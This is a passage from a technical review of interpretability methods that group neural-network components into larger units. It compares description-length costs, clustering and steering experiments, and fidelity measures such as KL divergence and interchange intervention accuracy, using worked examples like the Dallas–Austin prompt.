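Gauderis and colleagues prove that this total is an upper bound on the minimal length of the explanation. The network's overall function and the translation are enough to work out the explanation, so the explanation's minimal length is at most their combined length. The wiring and the function of every box are enough to reconstruct the overall function, so that function's length is at most the representation cost. Lowering the bound does not guarantee a shorter explanation, because the true minimum may be far below the bound both before and after the change.

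Their worked example is a classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Each parameter takes 8 bits to describe, and each box or wire takes 16.

| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts that share an intermediate result | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
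| Separate animal and colour parts | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Moving up the table means merging components. Putting the separate parts into one box removes six elements from the diagram but makes the description 352 bits longer, because the single box needs a weight from every input to every class. Gauderis and colleagues say that the particular bit values assigned matter less than the direction of the change. That is true of the step from the second row to the third, which removes both wiring and parameters, but less true of the first row, because the single box would have the shortest description of all if each box or wire took more than about 75 bits.

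The interpretation cost is not quantified because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues focus on reducing the representation cost while keeping faithfulness above a chosen minimum. They show that splitting a box shortens the total description only if the reduction in representation cost is at least as large as any increase in interpretation cost. This condition always holds if the code gives shorter lengths to decompositions that people find easier to interpret, but someone has to guess which ones those are. The need to guess is another form of Grünwald's difficulty with $L(H)$.

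### Earlier work on sparse autoencoders

Researchers applied description length to single features before they applied it to groups. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending a network's activations to someone who already has the decoder. The sender states which features are active and how strongly. With $L_0$ active features out of $D$, and $B$ bits for each activation, the length is at most about

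$$L_0(B + \log_2 D).$$

For an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per activation, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have one feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one is active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, which is 7 times 1,999, but the formula adds the two numbers, giving 2,006. The autoencoder still has the shortest code, though it reconstructs the activations less exactly than the other two.

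Minimizing the number of active features would favour the one-feature extreme. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead compared description lengths on images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders with equal reconstruction error. The narrowest autoencoders learned small fragments of digits, and the widest learned something close to whole digits. An autoencoder of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

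They also ask when two concepts should have a third feature for their combination. If each concept is present 10% of the time and they are independent, describing them with two features takes 0.94 bits per input, and adding a feature for the combination raises this slightly to 0.95. If the concepts instead occur together 8% of the time, adding the feature reduces the description length to 0.69 bits. The average number of active features falls in both cases, so it can't be used to tell when the third feature shortens the description.

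A short code can also favour features that mix concepts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows this in a toy model with more concepts than features. With three concepts and two features, replacing the feature for concept $j$ with one for $i$ and $j$ together reduces the error whenever $j$ occurs more often with $i$ than without it. Keeping one concept per feature then requires more active features or leaves more error. The model assumes that concepts have orthogonal directions and are either on or off, so the exact condition may not carry over to language models.

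Mencattini and colleagues also checked whether existing interpretability scores follow the predicted trade-off in autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma. For one type of autoencoder, a score based on descriptions written and judged by language models moved opposite to the prediction in 89% of comparisons. They attribute this to a problem with the score. But the theorem is about the best possible autoencoder for each budget, and trained autoencoders may fall short of that, so the problem may instead be with the comparison.

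### Merging pieces of weight matrices

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applied the idea to a network's weights, aiming to minimize what it calls "mechanistic description length". Bushnaq and colleagues extended that method and used it on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of many rank-one pieces, each the product of two vectors. A second network estimates which pieces are causally important at each token position, meaning that the model needs them there. Training encourages pieces that can be removed in any combination wherever they are unimportant. Each piece is one component of the circuit, although their paper calls it a "subcomponent" and uses "component" for a group of them.

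Each piece belongs to a single matrix, but a mechanism may use several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore merge pieces that tend to be important at the same positions. For $k$ groups, the cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i\right),$$

where $s_i$ is the number of positions at which at least one member of group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the group's rank, which here is just its number of pieces. The form is close to the autoencoder formula, with a cost for identifying each active unit and another for its contents.

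The two terms correspond to two imagined recipients. The first is studying a whole dataset and already has a list of all the groups, so $\log_2 k$ bits are enough to point to each active one. The second wants an explanation of a single position and has no list, so needs the matrices themselves. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. Merging reduces the number of pointers, but the second recipient must then receive a whole group even when only one member is important.

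The algorithm has five steps:

1. Put every piece in its own group.
2. For every pair of groups, calculate how much merging them would change the cost.
3. Rank the pairs from the lowest change to the highest and pick one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-0.2J}$, where $J$ is 0 for the best pair, 1 for the next and so on.
4. Merge that pair, and repeat from step 2 until only one group is left.
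5. Go back to the grouping at which the change in cost crossed zero.

The random choice helps the algorithm avoid early merges that look good but rule out better ones. When there are many pairs, the algorithm picks the best pair about 18% of the time and one of the best five about 63% of the time.

The change in cost from merging groups $i$ and $j$ is

$$(S - s_i - s_j)\log_2\tfrac{k-1}{k} + s_{ij}\log_2(k-1) - (s_i + s_j)\log_2 k + \alpha\big(s_{ij}(r_i + r_j) - s_i r_i - s_j r_j\big),$$

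where $S$ is the sum of all the $s_i$. The paper defines $s_{ij}$ as the number of positions at which both groups are important. In this formula it has to be the number at which either is, because a merged group counts as important whenever any of its members does. On the paper's definition, two groups that are never important together would have $s_{ij} = 0$, and merging them would seem to remove their entire cost.

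### A worked merge

Take 1,024 groups, so that a pointer costs 10 bits, and set $\alpha$ to 10. Two of the groups are single pieces, each important at 1,000 positions. Kept separate, they cost 2,000 × (10 + 10) = 40,000. Once merged, they have rank 2, so each position at which either is important costs 10 + 20 = 30. (A pointer to one of 1,023 groups is very slightly shorter, which the table ignores.)

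| Co-occurrence | Positions where either is important | Cost if separate | Cost if merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,200 | 40,000 | 36,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 40,000 | 45,000 |

Co-occurrence, or $\mathrm{co}$, is the probability that one piece is important given that the other is. For two equally active pieces, either is important at $(2 - \mathrm{co})s$ positions, and the change in cost is approximately $-\mathrm{co}\,s\log_2 k + 2\alpha s(1 - \mathrm{co})$. Merging lowers the cost if

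$$\alpha < \frac{\mathrm{co}}{1-\mathrm{co}}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 1,024 groups, the bound on $\alpha$ is 20 at a co-occurrence of 0.8 and 5 at 0.5. The table uses an $\alpha$ of 10, so merging lowers the cost only at 0.8. Bushnaq and colleagues give this same condition on $\alpha$, which follows only if $s_{ij}$ counts positions where either piece is important. If it counted positions where both are important, merging would lower the cost for every positive $\alpha$.

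The condition leaves out a small effect of having one group fewer, which is that every pointer in the description becomes about 0.0014 bits shorter. If all 1,024 groups are equally active, counting this reduction raises the two bounds to about 23.6 and 6.4. For $\alpha$ below about 0.72, merging then shortens the description even for two pieces that are never important at the same position.

Larger groups are harder to merge because each unnecessary inclusion brings in more pieces. In the approximate condition, the 2 under $\log_2 k$ becomes $r_i + r_j$. With $\alpha = 5$, two single pieces merge if their co-occurrence is above 0.5, while two ten-piece groups need a co-occurrence above about 0.91.

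### What the clustering cost leaves out

The change in description length from merging two groups depends on how often each is important, how often they are important together, and their ranks, but not on the sign of their effects. If two groups are always important at the same positions, merging them changes the description length by the same amount whether they push the output in the same direction or in opposite directions.

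The description length also has no term for prediction error, because the description includes every member's weights and merging discards none of them. Adding an unimportant member should be harmless too if the pieces can be removed in any combination, but in practice that is only partly true. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to remove unimportant pieces and measured the change in the model's output probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.83 after about 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. If a researcher also summarizes a group's activity with one number, the description length doesn't include the resulting errors.

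Bushnaq and colleagues rarely needed the algorithm because they could usually interpret the pieces without merging them. Their case studies therefore provide little evidence about how useful the merged groups are. They did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they acknowledge that better groupings may exist. When they repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between best matches was 0.32 for groups and 0.28 for single pieces, so merging made the results only slightly more reproducible.

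The algorithm can also miss pieces that work together at different positions. Induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, compare a query at one position with a key at another. The query and key pieces may never be important at the same position. Their co-occurrence is then zero, so the algorithm has no basis for grouping them.

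## Grouping components by their role

Merging by description length joins components that are important at the same positions, whatever they do there. Several newer methods instead compare what components respond to and how they affect the output. Researchers have tried three of these methods on the Dallas prompt. The three differ in what they compare and in how the number of groups is set.

| Method | What it compares | What decides the number of groups |
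|---|---|---|
| *ADAG* | Input tokens that drive each component and output tokens it promotes | A number the researcher picks |
| Birardi and Paulo | Activations on a few related prompts | Fixed thresholds and naming rules |
| Patel and colleagues | Written descriptions | Instructions to a language model |

### Attribution profiles

Arora and colleagues, who developed *ADAG*, start from MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Their algorithm has five steps:

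1. On each prompt, keep the neurons that contribute more than 0.5% of the combined logits of the five likeliest next tokens.
2. Give each neuron two profiles. The input profile lists how much of the neuron's activation $m$ comes from each input token, $x_i \cdot \partial m/\partial x_i$, where $x_i$ is the vector that represents the token in the first layer. The output profile lists how much the neuron adds to each candidate token's logit $\ell_j$, which is $m\,\partial \ell_j/\partial m$.
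3. For each pair of neurons, compute the cosine similarity $a$ of their input profiles and $c$ of their output profiles. Replace negative values with zero and take the harmonic mean, $2ac/(a+c)$.
4. Average this score over the prompts on which both neurons appear. Pairs that never appear together get zero.
5. Divide the neurons into $k$ groups by spectral clustering. This technique treats the scores as link strengths in a network, uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the network to give each neuron $k$ coordinates, and puts neurons with nearby coordinates together.

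The harmonic mean is low if either similarity is low. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If the output similarity is negative, the score is zero, which helps keep neurons with opposite effects in separate groups.

An output similarity of 1 means that two neurons affect the candidate logits in the same proportions. This is the rank-one case, in which a single weighted sum of the activations is enough to predict their combined effect on those logits. An unweighted sum may still fail to predict it, because cosine similarity ignores the strength of each neuron's effect. The profiles also leave out effects on components between the neurons and the output, so two neurons with similar profiles can still affect the logits through different intermediate components.

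Arora and colleagues set $k$ to 64 for a dataset of questions about state capitals, then zeroed the neurons in one group at a time. On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", its top answer was "Texas", at 93.4%. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Zeroing a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

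Arora and colleagues tested 25 groups on this question, and for 22 of them the probability of "Austin" changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. A description that put those 22 into one box might lose little, but only if removing them all together also has little effect. They do not report that test.

The grouping may already be too coarse elsewhere. None of the other 24 labels mentions Texas, so "Dallas Texas" seems to cover both the "Dallas" and "Texas" supernodes of the hand-drawn diagram. If it does, the description can't show the step from city to state, because that step happens inside one group. The 64 groups have to cover questions about many different states, so the grouping is less fine than it sounds.

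A second experiment gives a rough idea of how well one number can represent a group of neurons. Arora and colleagues took about 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give harmful advice about leftover pills, and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. For five of the groups, they report how the group's total attribution correlates with the rate of harmful answers across the variants, and how removing the group changes that rate on the original prompt. Without any intervention, the rate was 28%.

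| Group | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful answers after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% |

If the correlations reflected cause and effect, removing a group with a negative correlation would raise the rate, and removing one with a positive correlation would lower it. That happened for the first two groups but not for the other three. Arora and colleagues suggest that the "reminders" group supports instruction-following in general. The mismatch means that a group's total attribution can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. It doesn't prove that these groups are too coarse, because the variants also differ in other ways.

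### Responses to probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo sort transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B by how they respond to variations on the original prompt. They have a language model write four or five of these variations, called probes, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", then record where each feature peaks in each probe and how widely its activation spreads. One feature peaks on "is" in the original Dallas prompt and looks like a detector for that word. In the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", usually just before "capital", so they classify it as a feature that promotes "capital".

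Rules with fixed thresholds assign the roles, and the first rule that fits wins:

1. If a feature peaks on the same single token in at least 80% of the probes, it is a detector for that token.
2. If it lies in layer 7 or later and peaks mainly on function words, it promotes a nearby content word.
3. If its activation spreads over most of the probe, it represents a relationship.
4. Nearly all other features represent a concept.

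Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. The number of supernodes depends on how many different names the features receive, and nobody sets it by hand. The 458 features kept from the Dallas graph form eight supernodes. Five are named "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas" and "Austin", and the other three promote "capital", "Texas" and "Austin".

Birardi and Paulo test the groups by trying to make the model answer for a different state. They suppress the features of the original state, amplify those of the target state, and check whether the model names the target's capital. Only the Dallas graph has human-made groups for comparison, so in one set of tests Texas was always the target and each of the other 49 states was the source. The suppressed features always came from the automatic groups. The amplified features varied:

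| Features amplified | Average number per attempt | States redirected to Austin (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 96.5 | 40 |
| Human groups | 4.0 | 38 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 3.4 | 0 |
| 100 most influential features, unlabelled | 100 | 6 |

The automatic groups had about the same success rate as the human ones but used 24 times as many features. The success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many features a group should have.

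Birardi and Paulo call the condition with no successes a random control, but according to their appendix it used the same 22 features as the human groups, with the labels permuted. The experiment selects features to amplify by their labels, so a wrong label means the wrong features are amplified. The result shows that the match between labels and features matters, but not how well randomly chosen features would perform.

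The unlabelled features were also at a disadvantage because they got only one attempt per state, while the labelled groups got seven, one for each combination of city, state and capital features. In an earlier run, Birardi and Paulo gave the most influential features the automatic labels and allowed all seven combinations. The top 200 then succeeded for 82% of states, the same share as the automatic groups. They now consider that comparison unfair because the features relied on labels from the automatic method. But the result suggests that choosing the right subset to amplify matters more than how the larger set is picked.

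Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the automatic groups redirected the model 72.8% of the time. This figure counts the best of the seven combinations for each pair and includes a search for a better amplification strength where the default failed. With all three kinds of feature at the default strength, the rate was 31.4%. Amplifying only state and capital features gave 43.6%, so including the city features made things worse. Random features, matched for number and layer, succeeded for 0.7% of pairs after a similar search over strengths. (The appendix also gives 4.6% for random sets without the search. That is hard to reconcile with 0.7% for the best of several tries, but both are far below the rates for labelled groups.)

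Random features removed the original answer for 83% of pairs, compared with 93% for the labelled groups at the default strength. Removing the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a group is a sensible unit. *ADAG* does not compare its ablations with ablations of random sets of the same size, although its many groups with little effect partly serve as a comparison.

Some of the failed swaps suggest that a group was too broad. When Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect the model from Vermont to Kansas, it named the city of Hutchinson instead of the capital, Topeka. Changing the amplification strength did not help. They think the features in the "Kansas" group represent Kansas cities in general.

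### Descriptions grouped by a language model

Patel and colleagues group features using GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, instead of a similarity measure. The model first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Using these descriptions, the model proposes named groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. It can also leave features ungrouped.

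The model is instructed to merge two groups with the same role when keeping them apart would not help a reader understand the reasoning, but to keep features that represent a concept separate from features that promote the corresponding word. On the Dallas prompt, several neighbouring southern states might share a group while Texas keeps its own. These rules keep the detail a reader is likely to want, but the model isn't given the layers, the token positions or the connections between features, so it can't check whether a distinction matters to the network.

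Patel and colleagues tried the method on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about states and half about countries. In 97 cases it produced a group for the intermediate state or country. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the model failed to group them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. Setting the intermediate group's activation to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the activation raised it.

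Arithmetic was much harder. Lindsey and colleagues found that a language model adds numbers by two parallel routes, one that computes the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues grouped features on about 200 addition problems and had a language model classify the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. About 65% of the names referred to tokens in the problem, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and another 29% referred to producing a number. Only 12 names described an arithmetic mechanism. The names still scored well on tests of whether they fit the features in their groups.

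Using more groups would not necessarily fix this. If the features are described only as responding to digits, smaller groups may separate one digit from another without separating the two routes. Patel and colleagues think better descriptions and grouping instructions could recover the known structure, but they have not tested this.

The method also depends on components that are easy to describe. On the capitals questions it grouped 60% of transcoder features but only 22% of raw MLP neurons.

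### What joint steering shows about the members

In all these steering experiments, the researchers multiply every feature or neuron in a group by the same factor. Suppose a later component receives the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ of the members' activations. If the researcher multiplies every activation by $c$, the component receives

$$\sum_i w_i(cx_i) = c\sum_i w_i x_i.$$

The input to a linear reader changes by the factor $c$ whatever the weights are, so one number is enough to predict it on a given prompt, even if the members have nothing in common. As with patching a whole group, success shows that the group matters as a set, but not that its members are interchangeable.

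Steering several features together also pushes the model harder than steering one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives an example with three features related to philosophy of mind. Amplifying all three put philosophical vocabulary into 89% of outputs on unrelated prompts, while amplifying one of them by the same coefficient put it into none. Doubling the single feature's coefficient, to match the overall size of the push, raised the figure to 56%, so much of the group's apparent advantage came from the strength of the intervention.

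One experiment by Birardi and Paulo bears more directly on whether some members can replace others. In swaps meant to make the model name the founder of Facebook, amplifying all 67 target features sometimes worked, but amplifying only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential never did at any of four strengths. This is evidence against interchangeability, but all four strengths were at or above the default of 20. Some other swaps that failed at the default worked at a lower strength, so a few features might also have been enough at a strength below 20.

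Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give clearer evidence in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. They found two features in a language model that both respond to the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second left it unchanged. The second feature connects mainly to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

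A method that groups features by their descriptions would probably merge these two. Suppressing the merged group would change both answers, which would seem to confirm the grouping, even though a different feature is responsible for each change.

Goel and colleagues assembled ten sets of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each set by how likely they were to change the answer. On the scale they used, 0 means that the right feature always came first, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. The average score was 0.457 when the model saw only example texts, 0.381 when it also saw the features' most important downstream connections, and 0.355 when it saw the tokens the features promote as well. Because Goel and colleagues chose sets in which only one feature worked,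 the results don't show how often similar features behave differently. They do suggest that a grouping method should compare downstream connections, which none of the three methods does directly.

Features with similar descriptions can also activate on different inputs. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature described as "words related to coffee" responded to only two of the coffee terms tested, "frappuccino" and "arabica". A "coffee" group that included this feature would have different active members depending on the word.

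### Changing the number of groups

Other recent methods also set in advance how coarse the groups will be. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) has a language model give each component one of five tags, such as "router" or "aggregator", so merging by tag could produce at most five groups. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups features that tend to fire on the same texts. It links the 1% of pairs with the strongest statistical association, looks for densely linked communities and discards those with fewer than four features. This leaves 814 groups, a number that depends on the 1% and four-feature cut-offs.

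Components that fire together do not necessarily share a function either. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) therefore uses clustering only to propose groups of heads, then removes each group and checks whether the model gets worse at the relevant task. This guards against groups that do nothing, but it again intervenes on all the heads in a group at once.

None of these methods varies the number of groups in a fixed circuit and measures how well the grouped description predicts the network. Arora and colleagues compared groupings with 16 and 64 groups, but only on properties of the clusters, such as the silhouette score. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members are much closer to their own group than to the next one. It was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. These low scores indicate that the neurons do not fall into clearly separate groups in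 either case. The steering results on the capitals questions are for 64 groups only.

Birardi and Paulo checked whether features fall naturally into four roles. They clustered about 8,000 features from their four datasets, and the best number of clusters was 8, 10 or 13, depending on which of three statistical criteria they used. The four roles are therefore coarser than the data suggest, but Birardi and Paulo did not test whether a finer set would make the swaps more successful.

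Patel and colleagues varied the number of features they gave the language model. With the top 50, it put 27 features into about seven groups on average. With the full graph, it put 208 features into about eight groups. The average group grew from 4 to 26 members, and the labels fit their members no worse. But the larger groups also covered more of the graph, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of coarser merging from that of less pruning. It also doesn't test any predictions about the network.

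*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) comes closer to the missing experiment. It varies the settings of a clustering algorithm and tests the clusters by steering, but it clusters 500 possible continuations of a text rather than the components of a circuit.

*ADAG* would be a convenient starting point for a proper test because a researcher can compute the similarity scores once and reuse them for any number of groups, $k$. However, spectral clustering runs separately for each $k$, so the 16 groups may not be unions of the 64. A difference in fidelity between the two groupings could therefore come from moving neurons between groups as well as from merging groups. To isolate the effect of merging, each coarser grouping would have to combine whole groups from the finer one.

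## Choosing a fidelity measure that reacts to merging

To compare a fine grouping with a coarser one built from it, researchers need a fidelity measure that depends on the grouping, but most of the measures they report for circuits do not. If two unlike supernodes from the Dallas diagram, "Dallas" and "capital", are merged into one box with one number for its state, a change of city looks the same as a change of question in the new description. A useful measure should therefore show lower fidelity after the merge.

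| Measure | What it compares | Does it change when two unlike groups merge? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, faithfulness score | Margin between two answers | No, if members keep their own activations |
| KL divergence | Probabilities of all tokens | No, if members keep their own activations |
| Completeness, replacement | Influence through grouped features and total influence | No |
| Detection scores | A group's written description and its members | Only if one description no longer fits |
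| Interchange intervention accuracy | Predicted and actual output after a swap | Only if the swaps stay the same and the prediction uses the group summary |

### Logit difference and KL divergence

The faithfulness score is a rescaled logit difference, the margin by which a model favors one token over another. When researchers compute this score for a circuit, each component in the circuit still computes its own activation and passes it along its own connections. Grouping the components doesn't change this computation, so every grouping of the same components gets the same score.

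KL divergence compares the whole output distribution. If the model gives token $i$ probability $p_i$ and the circuit gives it $q_i$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose the model gives "Austin" 60%, "Dallas" 15% and all other tokens combined 25%, while the circuit gives 20%, 5% and 75%. "Austin" is four times as likely as "Dallas" in both cases, so the logit difference is the same. But the KL divergence is 0.55 (if the other tokens keep their relative proportions), because the circuit has moved 50 percentage points of probability to other tokens.

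Accuracy can hide such changes too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. Every circuit from the four larger models kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy, yet the KL divergences across all 75 circuits ranged from 0.21 to 0.71. KL divergence is therefore a stricter comparison of outputs than accuracy, but it is no more sensitive to grouping than the logit difference.

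### Scores above 1 and averages over inputs

Faithfulness scores can be far above 1. One sentence-processing circuit from 2024 scored 3.48. In the earlier subject–verb example, where "are" leads by 4 in the full model and trails by 2 in the corrupted run, a score of 3.48 would mean a lead of almost 19. Scores can also be extreme because the full and corrupted runs barely differ. If they differ by only 0.2, a circuit that overshoots the full model by 0.5 scores 3.5. Because any score above 1 means the circuit overshoots the full model, the distance from 1 is more useful than the score itself. A merge that moves the score from 0.9 to 1.3 increases that distance from 0.1 to 0.3, which makes the description less accurate.

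Averaging over prompts can also hide errors on individual prompts. Suppose the full model has a lead of 4 on each of two prompts, and the corrupted runs have a lead of 0. A circuit with a lead of 1 on the first prompt and 7 on the second scores 0.25 and 1.75 on them separately, but its average lead is 4, which gives it an overall score of 1.

Merging tends to produce errors that cancel when averaged. In the earlier example of A and B feeding into C, the merged description predicts an input of 5 when the true input is 6.5 in one case and 3.5 in the other, so the average error is zero. Averaging the absolute errors avoids this cancellation. The errors on the worst few percent of inputs are also worth reporting separately.

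Failures on single inputs appear to matter in real circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which a well-known circuit for naming the person who receives something failed systematically on certain types of ordinary input. In their own experiments with the four larger models, two circuits for the same model were both right or both wrong on only 78–93% of examples, even though their average accuracies were often close.

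### Completeness and replacement

Attribution graphs have two scores of their own. Birardi and Paulo define completeness as the fraction of the input to the subgraph's nodes that comes from grouped features, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Let $S$ be the set of all grouped features, $I_t$ the influence of node $t$ on the output, and $f_{s\to t}$ the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. Their definition then amounts to

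$$\text{completeness}(S)=\frac{\sum_t I_t\sum_{s\in S} f_{s\to t}}{\sum_t I_t}.$$

Replacement is the fraction of influence from input tokens to output logits that flows through grouped features. Both scores depend only on which features belong to $S$, so merging eight groups into one wouldn't change either score.

For the Dallas prompt, the 458 features in Birardi and Paulo's eight automatic groups give a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. The 21 features in the five human groups give 0.70 and 0.30. The automatic graph scores higher because it keeps about 22 times as many features. The two scores help show whether pruning has gone too far, but not whether merging has.

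Recomputing the scores from the merged edges would not fix this, because a bad merge could raise them. Suppose an input token connects directly to feature A, but reaches feature B only through an ungrouped feature U. B drives the output, and A has no effect on it. The replacement score is 0, since the only path to the output runs through U. Merging A and B creates a box that drives the output and, if the two features receive equal amounts of input, gets half its input directly from the token. The recomputed score is 0.5, but it counts a path that does not exist in the network.

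### Detection scores

Patel and colleagues test groups through their descriptions. A language model writes one description for the whole group, and two tasks measure how well it fits:

- In feature detection, a model sees the group's description and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one feature that belongs to the group.
- In text detection, it sees ten text excerpts and has to pick the five that activate a member.

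Guessing scores 10% on one test and 50% on the other, and randomly formed groups score 22.1% and 54.7%. The scores therefore fall when a group's members have nothing in common, but they change much less with group size. When the average group grew from about 4 features to about 26, text detection rose from 81.7% to 83.2% and feature detection rose from 80.8% to 93.4%.

The choice of wrong answers may explain part of that rise. They come from ungrouped features in the same graph. As the method groups more features, the ones left over are probably less relevant to the prompt and easier to rule out. Because the wrong answers come only from ungrouped features, merging "Dallas" with "capital" doesn't change them, and a description such as "Dallas and capital cities" may still be enough to pick out the merged group's members.

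The method's last step, which merges or drops groups, comes closer to testing a merge. It reduces the average number of groups per graph from 11.1 to 8.3. Feature detection rises from 92.3% to 93.4%, and text detection from 82.1% to 83.2%. The step also removes about 43 features from the groups, so merging may not have caused the increases, but there is no sign that it lowered either score.

Drawing the wrong answers from other groups would make the task harder without solving the problem. While "Dallas" and "Texas" features are in separate groups, they can serve as wrong answers for each other that are hard to rule out. Merging the groups removes those wrong answers, so the score could go up.

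On 20 arithmetic graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection, even though they missed the two routes of addition. Patel and colleagues conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) tests the coarse model's predictions about the network. A researcher copies a group's state from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, makes the corresponding swap in the coarse model, and checks whether the two outputs agree. IIA is the share of swaps in which the outputs agree.

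Accuracy under swaps can react to merging only if the researcher keeps the same swaps after the merge. Suppose the base prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the source prompt asks for the largest city of the state containing Oakland. With separate groups for the place and the question, the researcher can swap the place alone and predict "Sacramento". Once the groups are merged, swapping the place alone changes only part of a group, so a researcher who allows only whole-group swaps will drop that test. The remaining swap changes both the place and the question, so the predicted answer is "Los Angeles", the source prompt's own answer. Accuracy may then rise because the researcher has dropped the harder test.

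In the extreme case, one group contains everything that affects the answer, so every swap reproduces the source answer and IIA is 100%. Bayat Makou and colleagues came close to this when they tested whether inputs with rare and common tokens have interchangeable representations. They copied the whole residual stream at the prediction position from one input to another, and in the four larger models the output followed the source input at least 94% of the time. That answers their question, but it doesn't show how to divide up the components that wrote to the stream.

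To compare two groupings, a researcher should take the swaps from the finer one and use both descriptions to predict the results. The merged description's prediction has to come from the new value of its group summary.

### Planted errors in simulated systems

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* tests more than thirty metrics on ten systems for which the right explanation is known, including a gas, a predator–prey model, logic circuits, a small transformer and a simulated processor. It checks whether each metric can tell a system's valid explanation from deliberately broken alternatives.

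The paper also introduces a metric called the causal abstraction error, or CAE. It is the average disagreement between the two models over sampled interventions:

$$\mathrm{CAE}=\mathbb{E}_{\nu,\mu}\Big[D\big(Y_{\text{coarse}}(\nu),\ \tau(Y_{\text{detailed}}(\mu))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\nu$ is an intervention on the coarse model, $\mu$ is a matching one on the detailed model, $\tau$ translates detailed outcomes into coarse ones, and $D$ measures the difference. The full version also perturbs variables that the explanation leaves out. If those variables are irrelevant, the outcome should not change.

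Six smaller experiments each contain one planted error. A metric detects the error if its scores over 100 runs differ significantly between the valid and the broken explanation.

| Planted error | IIA | CAE without perturbing omitted variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted variable scales the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Two omitted variables form a hidden XOR path | Missed | Missed | Caught |
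| An intermediate value has the wrong scale | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The explanation invents an effect of $m$ on $y$ | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The rule is wrong for a state no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The explanation leaves out a real effect of $m$ on $y$ | Missed | Caught | Caught |

No metric based only on outputs, input sensitivity or information content consistently detected errors across the six. Several of these metrics reward compression, and one is based on minimum description length, but a short description that fits the data can still be wrong about the mechanism.

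The XOR case is the most relevant to grouping. In the explanation, $y$ copies $m$. In the broken version, $y$ is 1 if $m$ is 1 or if exactly one of two omitted variables, $a$ and $b$, is 1. On ordinary inputs $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so the second path has no effect. Setting $a$ to 1 while $b$ and $m$ are 0 exposes the path by making $y$ 1. A researcher who merged $a$ and $b$ and always set them to the same value would not detect it, however many tests they ran.

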